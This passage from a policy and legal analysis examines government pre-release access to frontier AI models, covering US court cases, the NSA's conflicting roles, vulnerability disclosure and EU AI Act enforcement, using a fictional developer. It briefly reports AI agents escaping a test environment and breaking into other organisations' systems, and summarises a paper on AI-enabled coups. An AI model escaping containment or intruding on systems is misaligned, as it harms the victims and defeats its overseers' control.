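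Both decisions remain in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided yet whether to rehear the case.

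Courts have therefore stopped the government from using its power over the whole economy to punish a critic, but have let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own systems. Neither case was about a release. Suppose Larkfield refuses to delay Heron, says so publicly and then loses all its federal work. Under Lin's reasoning, Larkfield would have a good claim if officials were reacting to its public statement. If they were reacting only to the refusal, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would be more helpful to the government. Even then, the 2018 act would fit poorly, because Heron's launch date has little to do with how it works on a Pentagon computer.

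Lin granted her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that speed, a suit filed on the day of the June export order would have produced an injunction on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls. Courts can issue emergency orders faster. But Lin's APA findings would not have helped Anthropic against an export order, so it would have had to rely on the Constitution and on proof that the department had gone far beyond its powers.

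### What a testing agreement can promise

Developers could try to get by contract what no statute gives them. An agreement between Larkfield and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might contain promises such as these:

| Promise | What Larkfield would gain | What it would still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use | CAISI uses Heron only for testing | Larkfield may be unable to detect other uses |
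| No onward sharing | CAISI keeps Heron and the results to itself | Other agencies can learn about Heron elsewhere |
| No effect on release | CAISI won't seek a delay | BIS and the White House can still seek one |

These promises give Larkfield little protection if the document isn't a binding contract, and the 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly weren't. If it is binding, Larkfield can normally sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, but can't get an injunction there. A suit for money can still be useful. In 2008 that court found that the Air Force had broken a research agreement with a small company, Spectrum Sciences & Software, by disclosing its proprietary information. A federal employee who leaks trade secrets without authority also commits a crime, but only the government can prosecute it.

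A promise about other agencies is harder to enforce. Although a federal contract is in principle with the United States as a whole, an official can only promise what their own office has authority to promise, and the other party bears the risk if the official exceeds that authority. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat was insured. The regulations excluded reseeded wheat, so the farmers got nothing when the crop failed. CAISI's director likewise can't promise that the National Security Agency will delete a copy of Heron or that BIS won't restrict it, unless those agencies sign too.

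Even BIS couldn't easily sign away its power to regulate. Courts won't read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power unless its terms are unmistakable, and an official would rarely have authority to agree to such terms. A contract can sometimes make the government pay for using its power. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. A developer could ask for a similar promise to cover losses from a delayed launch, but few agencies could accept, because federal law generally forbids them to take on open-ended debts that Congress hasn't funded.

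The Pentagon dispute shows another weakness of limits on use. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and its two limits on Claude were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If a military user had broken them, the company might never have known. A developer can address this by training the model to refuse prohibited uses. But the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to enforce contract terms through training as a reason to exclude it. Unless that ruling changes, a developer that negotiates limits with the Pentagon has to either rely on a contract it can't check or train the model to enforce the limits and possibly be deemed a supply-chain risk.

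Contract terms still help with ordinary testing, because they give honest officials clear instructions and create a record if something goes wrong. But they don't protect the release decision, because the officials most likely to intervene in it aren't parties to the contract.

### Testers and deciders under one president

CAISI has no founding statute, so the Commerce Department could close it or give it a different job without asking Congress. Its staff have no legal duty to publish their findings and no legal protection if the White House dislikes the results. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments, and it had no legal grounds to object.

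Congress could give the centre a basis in statute, but it can no longer do much to make a regulator independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. A 1914 law, which the Court upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, had let him remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the older case survives only as an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

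A commission that could block AI models would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members if they approved a model he disliked or blocked one he wanted. A body that only tested models and published its measurements might fit the exception, but the Court hasn't said how far the exception extends. The ruling doesn't affect judges, whom the president can't fire, so Congress can still require an agency to meet deadlines and give written reasons, and let developers appeal to a court.

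Rules can also separate the people who assess a risk from the people who act on it. The Pentagon's regulations require a supply-chain designation under section 3252 to rest on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment of Anthropic came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the company's contract at the time. The Pentagon said that his office had taken over the job in a reorganisation, but it hadn't amended the regulations. Lin held that this broke the rules, and that the error wasn't harmless, because Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

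A court can enforce a separation of roles inside the executive if a regulation requires the separation and a statute allows review. Pre-release testing has no such regulation or statute. CAISI tests models for the commerce secretary, who can also restrict them through BIS, and Executive Order 14409 does not separate the officials who assess a model from those who ask for its delay. If one official did both, section 5(c) would prevent a developer from enforcing the order against that official.

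## Agencies that both defend and regulate

Five parts of the US government do most of the official work on unreleased models: the NSA, the Pentagon (which includes the NSA), the Commerce Department, the Treasury and CISA. Each has several jobs, some of which give it a stake in when a model is released.

### Who does what

The NSA has the widest mix of roles. It spies on foreign communications, helps protect the government's most sensitive networks and, under Executive Order 14409, sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gives this decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

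The NSA also uses the models. It was one of roughly 40 organisations that got Mythos Preview in the spring, according to Curry (2026), *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency first tried the model on its own systems, then on Microsoft's software, and then began exploring offensive operations, which means breaking into other people's networks. The claim about offensive use comes from the Financial Times. The newspaper also reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work at the NSA to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. TechSpot notes that it is unclear whether the agency has used Mythos in a live campaign.

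The Pentagon is a large customer of AI models. On 5 June 2026, three days after signing the executive order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier, as it did with Anthropic.

Commerce tests models through CAISI and restricts their export through its export-control bureau. In July 2025, Trump also ordered it to promote exports of American AI, so the same department is responsible for both promoting and restricting the export of American models.

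The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury also supervises national banks through one of its bureaus. The Brennan Center thinks the Treasury understands threats to banking but lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI.

CISA comes closest to being purely a defender. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third. A letter from 35 members of Congress, published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), cites an April Axios report that CISA did not have access to Mythos. If that report is correct, the NSA got Mythos before CISA, the main civilian defender.

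| Agency | Overlapping roles | Decision at risk | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Tester and intelligence user | Whether to ask for a delay | Later release, so that fewer people can find the flaws it uses |
| NSA | Sets the threshold and uses the models | Which models are covered | Too many, since each one brings early access |
| Commerce | Tester and regulator | What CAISI reports | Towards the result the secretary wants |
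| Commerce | Promoter and regulator | Whether to restrict an American model | Too lenient, particularly if a Chinese rival is close |
| CISA | Tester and defender | How long defenders need | Later release, because CISA gets the blame for break-ins but not for lost sales |
| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse and supervises banks | Whose flaws get fixed first | Towards banks, at the expense of water companies, for example |
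| Pentagon | Customer and excluder of suppliers | Whether a developer is a security risk | Harsh on one that refuses its terms, lenient on one it depends on |

The directions in the table are inferences from each agency's incentives, not findings about its behaviour. Several favour delay, since an agency that already has a model loses little while everyone else waits. Commerce's job of promoting exports favours earlier release, which may be one reason the department could restrict Fable 5 in June and publicly welcome its return eighteen days later.

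### A flaw worth keeping

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, lets the NSA test a checkpoint of Heron in February. Heron finds a flaw in a router that thousands of American clinics use. A foreign defence ministry uses the same router, and the flaw would let the NSA read the ministry's messages. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the clinics can install a patch, but so can the ministry.

American agencies decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests at stake. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for purposes such as intelligence. The procedure works roughly like this:

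1. The agency that learned of the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to talk. After that, a review board of ten departments and agencies votes.
4. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
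5. If the decision is to disclose, the manufacturer should normally hear within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

Each agency in the table has a seat on the board, directly or through its parent department. The clinics don't, and neither does Larkfield.

The process appears to cover the router flaw, because it applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge of" a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It shouldn't matter whether an analyst, a contractor or an unreleased model found it. But under the charter, agreements with private partners, including nondisclosure agreements, may limit what the government can disclose. If Larkfield's testing agreement made everything Heron produced confidential, the NSA might be unable to warn the manufacturer, or might use the clause as an excuse not to. Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure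 terms, but their wording is secret. Larkfield could avoid the problem by insisting that the terms exclude flaws in other companies' products.

The process does not cover a flaw that Larkfield's staff find with Heron until the government learns of it. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a discussion with a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private-sector equities process. Aspen Digital argues that individual organisations, however well-meaning, should not decide who gets advanced access, and wants best practices to come from public debate.

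It is also unclear what officials do with flaws in the model itself. A prompt that switches off Heron's safeguards could plausibly count as a flaw under the charter. If foreign officials used Heron, the NSA might prefer to keep that prompt secret from Larkfield, even though Larkfield had provided the model so that testers could find such problems.

The process also has a capacity problem. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year, including ten flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered. Anthropic's 5,087 reports to open-source projects are about 130 times as many. A board that votes on each flaw individually could not handle close to that many. In May, the members of Congress asked whether the process needs to change to handle AI-discovered flaws, but the Federal Register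 text of the executive order, signed three weeks later, doesn't mention it.

Outsiders can't calculate what share of flaws the government keeps secret, because the number it reviews is classified. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws were patched. The law requires a public appendix every year, but Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, found only the 2023 appendix. Zetter also notes that some flaws are exempt from review.

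### How the release date affects the secret

A secret flaw is useful to a spy only until someone else finds it. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied about 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders independently discovered 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, the NSA could keep the router flaw secret for a year with a fairly low risk of someone else finding it, but the clinics could be harmed if someone did.

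Guariglia (2026), testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* that AI makes such bets much worse. As flaws get easier to find, more people will find the same ones, so fixing a flaw promptly becomes more valuable than before and keeping it secret less so. Suppose that once Heron is on general sale, there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds the router flaw. The chance that it stays secret for a year is then 0.9¹², or about 28%, compared with 94% at RAND's rate.

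An agency that keeps the flaw secret therefore has a reason to want Heron's release delayed. So does an agency that has told the manufacturer and wants clinics to have time to install the patch. Both would ask Larkfield for the same three weeks, and both could honestly cite national security. But in the first case nobody is repairing the routers, so the delay gives the NSA more time to spy, and the clinics are just as vulnerable when it ends.

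Guariglia's main example of the harm from secrecy is EternalBlue, a program the NSA built to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many users had not installed it.

Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued after WannaCry that disclosing every flaw would be dangerous and would not by itself secure networks. Schneier replied in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that nobody disputes that security takes more than disclosure. Ledgett's point has some force, since many of WannaCry's victims had ignored an available patch, and intelligence from a foreign ministry could be worth more than a small reduction in risk to clinics. His argument is weaker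 for a flaw that a commercial model can find, because the NSA can expect to lose the use of that flaw soon anyway.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA has had a conflict like this before, with an encryption standard. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a set rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. The generator starts with a secret number *s*. It releases most of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* as its random output, then uses the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret.

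This is safe only if nobody knows how the two points are related. Suppose whoever chose them knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From the output, they can work out *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

That gives them the next secret and therefore every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each coordinate, but an attacker can just try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this weakness in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew *d*, and nobody has publicly proved that it did. But in September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and become its sole editor. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the method the default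 in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

Others could exploit the design too. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered that intruders had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that the changes included a different *Q*. Whoever chose the new *Q* could probably decrypt some customers' traffic.

NIST had relied on the NSA's expertise and published the standard without settling the doubts about the method. In 2014 outside reviewers told NIST to develop more expertise so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently. CAISI would need the same ability if it had to assess an NSA claim that Heron was too dangerous to release.

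In December 2013 a review group that President Obama had set up recommended that the NSA concentrate on foreign intelligence, that its defensive branch become a separate agency within the Pentagon, and that different people run the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. It also said the government should not undermine encryption standards and should get unknown software flaws fixed quickly, except in rare cases where it needed them to gather important intelligence.

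Obama kept one officer in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command. In 2016 the NSA moved further from the advice by merging its defensive and spying branches, although it set up a new cybersecurity directorate three years later. The advice on software flaws had more effect. The White House took a larger part in the equities process and published its charter in 2017. Dual_EC_DRBG is good evidence that combined roles can damage trust in a standard, but nobody has tested whether splitting the NSA would have prevented that damage.

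### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress separated promotion from regulation in nuclear power. A 1954 law had required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics thought the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. In hearings that began in 1972, experts from the commission and its laboratories questioned the emergency cooling systems that the commission's managers defended.

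The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC had no duty to help the industry grow, and it was sometimes willing to impose large costs on reactor owners. In March 1979, for example, it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in their earthquake protection calculations.

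Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The regulatory staff had kept their old habits when the 1974 act moved them to the new agency.

The split also left out much of the military side. The Energy Department and its predecessors continued to make nuclear weapons and supervise the safety of their own plants, some of which caused severe pollution. Congress created an outside safety board for the plants in 1988, but gave it mainly the power to make recommendations. A new regulator of AI releases could have a similar gap if it covered what companies sell but not what the NSA and the Pentagon do with the same models.

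Some critics think the separation went too far and produced a regulator, the NRC, that was blamed for accidents but not for power stations that were never built. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The separation also did not protect the NRC from the president. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

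### The removal of Collin Burns

CAISI has far less legal protection than the NRC. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but he was out after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job.

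*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department thus disputes how far Burns had got but doesn't give another reason for dropping him.

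Officials could legitimately have worried about a former Anthropic employee testing the models of Anthropic and its competitors, since giving up shares does not remove friendships or loyalties. But his previous jobs were known when Commerce chose him, and the usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to keep the person out of particular decisions. If the Post is right, the quarrel with Anthropic mattered more than the conflict of interest.

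Fall resigned about three months later, leaving the director of NIST to run the centre as well, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* adds that the White House had not named CAISI among the agencies that developed Gold Eagle.

There is no public evidence that Burns's removal changed a test result, but his successors may adjust their reports to suit what they think the White House wants. If the commerce secretary wants to delay Heron and CAISI finds it no more dangerous than models already on sale, the director has to decide how clearly to report that. The order to stop publishing makes it easier to leave out an unwelcome finding. Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research where possible and to have it work alongside the NSA.

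### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

A more serious worry is that leaders with exclusive access to the best models could use them to take or keep power illegally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups often fail because too many refuse. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check. The paper warns about systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the strongest abilities in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

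Guariglia makes the related point that following somebody used to take a lot of work, which protected most people from surveillance, and that AI can do much of that work cheaply.

Access before release gives the government some exclusivity. Suppose a new best model appears every 90 days and the government gets each one 30 days before anyone else outside the developer. The government then has a better model than every other outsider a third of the time, and would have one all the time if officials extended the period to 90 days. The America First Policy Institute would widen this access by making any system at or above a state-of-the-art threshold subject to disclosure, whatever its stage of development.

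There are good objections to applying the coup argument here. Davidson and his co-authors are mostly concerned with systems far more capable than Mythos, which can break into networks but can't replace an army. The developer also has the model before the government does, and if it provides access through an interface, it can monitor the government's use and cut it off. Keeping the state away from unreleased models would leave exclusive access to company executives, whom Davidson and his co-authors also consider a danger. By that reasoning, the wider access that the America First Policy Institute wants could make it harder for a company to keep a project secret.

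These objections are convincing for a 30-day test by an agency that then deletes its copy, but less so if the executive branch holds the weights, chooses which companies get the model next and can extend its own head start without telling Congress. Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, so that no group can use them unopposed. Giving access only to US agencies doesn't achieve that, even if five take part, because they all answer to the same president.

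### Reasons to keep the roles together

The NSA knows which systems foreign hackers are attacking and how, so it can test Heron against those methods. A civilian tester without that information might spend a month on attacks that no serious adversary would use. NSA staff already have security clearances, which can take many months to get, so they can start on the first day of a 30-day window. Few people can judge whether a model's attack would work in practice. A second agency might have to recruit them from the NSA, and CAISI's small budget would not pay for many.

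Britain has deliberately combined some of these functions. Since 2016, its National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public, has been part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. GCHQ uses its own equities process to decide whether to disclose flaws. But Britain has not given GCHQ or UK AISI the power to approve models, so its example is better support for combining spying with defence than for combining either with regulation.

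Separate American agencies also come into conflict with each other. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Giving more bodies a say in a release could lead to more such disputes, and Larkfield would have to wait while they settled them.

These are strong reasons for NSA experts to help test Heron and for CAISI to see what they find, but weaker reasons for the NSA to advise on the release date, since the scarce skill is in the testing. Another official could choose the date, but would need to know whether the NSA had told the router's manufacturer about the flaw. Otherwise, the official couldn't tell whether a request for time was meant to allow the clinics to be patched or the spying to continue.

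## Release rules in the European Union, China and US states

A developer that sells its model worldwide must also follow other governments' written release rules. The European Union lets developers launch without permission but can restrict a model after launch, or before launch in an emergency. China requires companies to complete a filing before offering certain AI services to the public. California and Illinois rely on published safety plans and outside auditors.

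### A launch in the European Union

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional American developer, wants to sell Heron in Europe from 1 April 2027. Heron is a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, so the EU's AI Act puts duties on Larkfield as its provider.

The first duty may arise months before the launch. Larkfield must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train Heron, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with this much computation poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. Larkfield can argue that Heron is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, Larkfield has extra duties but can still launch.

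By 1 April, Larkfield needs technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and a representative in the EU. Because of the systemic risk, it must also run adversarial tests on Heron, reduce the dangers it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence.

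Developers that sign a voluntary Code of Practice promise to give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, a report on each model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. In some cases they can send the full report up to 15 working days later, so customers could start using Heron before the AI Office receives it.

Larkfield then launches Heron. It needs no general approval and has no waiting period, so officials can't delay the release by failing to act. But no EU official has to examine Heron before it becomes available to the EU's 450 million people.

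### From a question to a recall

If the AI Office becomes worried about Heron, it has four main powers:

1. *Questions.* The Commission can demand Larkfield's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* page shows that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for misleading answers.
2. *Testing.* The AI Office can evaluate Heron after consulting a board of national representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so when the answers to its questions are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists.
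3. *Measures.* The Commission can ask Larkfield to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, restrict Heron's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
4. *Fines.* Under Article 101, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Larkfield can be liable for breaking the Act, giving false answers, refusing access or ignoring a measure.

The Act calls the third power a "request", but it works like an order because Larkfield can be fined for refusing it. Larkfield could refuse a phone call from the White House without facing such a fine.

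The conditions for restricting a model are looser than those for demanding risk reduction. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets the Commission demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as every measure under the article must be. A court would probably still demand strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

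A fine may be too small to enforce a long restriction. If Larkfield's annual turnover is €4 billion, the maximum fine is €120 million. A restriction that costs it €10 million a week would cost more than the fine after 12 weeks, so a developer that cared only about money might prefer to pay. But the Commission could probably fine the developer again if it kept refusing, and few large companies would want to be seen defying a recall.

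Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If Larkfield offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement with the US Commerce Department in June worked similarly, but the European process requires a formal decision, which Larkfield could read and challenge.

#### Stopping a model before launch

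The European Commission adopted detailed procedural rules on 20 July 2026, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The official text, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), includes two powers that go well beyond asking questions.

The European Commission's evaluation of a model can include its weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do, so the developer can't see how officials use the model, even if they reach it through an interface. But access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and independent experts who test for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential.

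The second is an emergency power to keep a model off the market. The Commission can use it before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The EU claims this power even though it does not generally require approval before release.

Larkfield could reasonably object that the AI Act authorised the Commission to write rules about evaluations and about proceedings that lead to fines, and that this may not cover a new power to block a launch. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's sale, and that the new rules only allow it to act sooner.

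Larkfield could also deny that it had broken any rules yet. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, so there may be few to breach before release. One possible exception is the duty to notify the Commission about the training threshold. The emergency power therefore works better against a developer that has hidden a model than against one that has followed every rule but whose model seems dangerous.

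#### How Larkfield can object

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a clause that gives companies facing measures against a model the procedural rights in a 2019 product safety law. That law requires officials to give the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they decide. In an emergency they can act at once, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

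Larkfield has stronger safeguards against fines. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to submit a reply of up to 50 pages. Larkfield can then see the documents behind the findings, though outside lawyers and experts get a fuller version than the company does. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

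Larkfield can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, usually within two months. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But a lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision, and a judgment often takes more than a year. To get the decision suspended in the meantime, Larkfield would have to ask the court's president for emergency relief and show that waiting would cause serious harm that money couldn't repair. Lost sales alone seldom meet that standard. Being heard before the decision may therefore help Larkfield more than challenging it in court afterwards.

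### What the Act leaves out

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If Larkfield builds a version of Heron only for a French intelligence agency, that version is outside the Act. Larkfield would still owe all its duties for the version on general sale, even if an army buys it.

This matters more for the state than for the developer. The AI Act binds the Commission when it acts as a regulator, but puts hardly any limits on governments that want early access for their own purposes. A French agency could get Heron in February, find a flaw in a widely used router and keep it secret to use for spying, and the Act would not cover this. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the Act also doesn't stop an official in Paris from asking Larkfield for a delay.

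The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts believe the Act does not apply to such incidents because of this exemption.

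The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This reading has practical appeal, since a model that breaks into a company does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. But an accidental escape isn't clearly a "test" in real-world conditions, and the exemption doesn't mention escapes. The exemption also doesn't cover models already on the market, so whether the Act applies may differ from one incident to another.

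### The Commission's powers in use

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models came into force on 2 August 2026. The AI Office had said it would rather begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), but it sent its first formal questions the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because he is a lawyer who represents providers and saw the process at first hand.

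One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

It isn't entirely clear how binding the first letters were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about some other AI products. Article 91 contains no such exception for providers of general-purpose models, who "shall supply the information", so ignoring a letter would have been risky.

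When asked on 11 September what the EU could do about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it was new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI Office sent the two companies further questions on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which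 models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked full information, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that investigations could come next. The "investigation" in the October headlines therefore seems to have meant information-gathering, not a formal case. By late November, the Commission appears not to have found any infringement or imposed any fine or restriction.

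The EU's access to models has improved, though perhaps not because of the Act. In the spring, the EU depended on companies offering access. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported, while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide Mythos. The Commission said then that it would ensure access "if needed" once its powers started in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before August, and there is no public sign that the Commission has ordered anyone to hand over a model under Article 92.

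Staffing may explain some of the caution. The European Commission's AI Office has 140 staff members, 40 of whom work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Those 40 people have to supervise every advanced model sold in Europe.

An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the Commission to go further and use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also complains that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The Commission's difficulty in finding out what happened over the summer supports that complaint, but it is weaker evidence for removing a model, because about three months of formal questions have not publicly established that anyone broke the Act.

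### Filing an AI service in China

China regulates the public launch of AI services, mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls online content, runs the launch procedure.

The requirement covers services in China with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes most public chatbots. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model for its own use, or for research, without offering it to the Chinese public.

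Suppose a Chinese developer wants to open a chatbot to everyone. It first assesses its own service against a technical standard. The 2024 version of that standard lists 31 risks, from subverting state power to discrimination and breach of copyright, and sets pass marks that include these:

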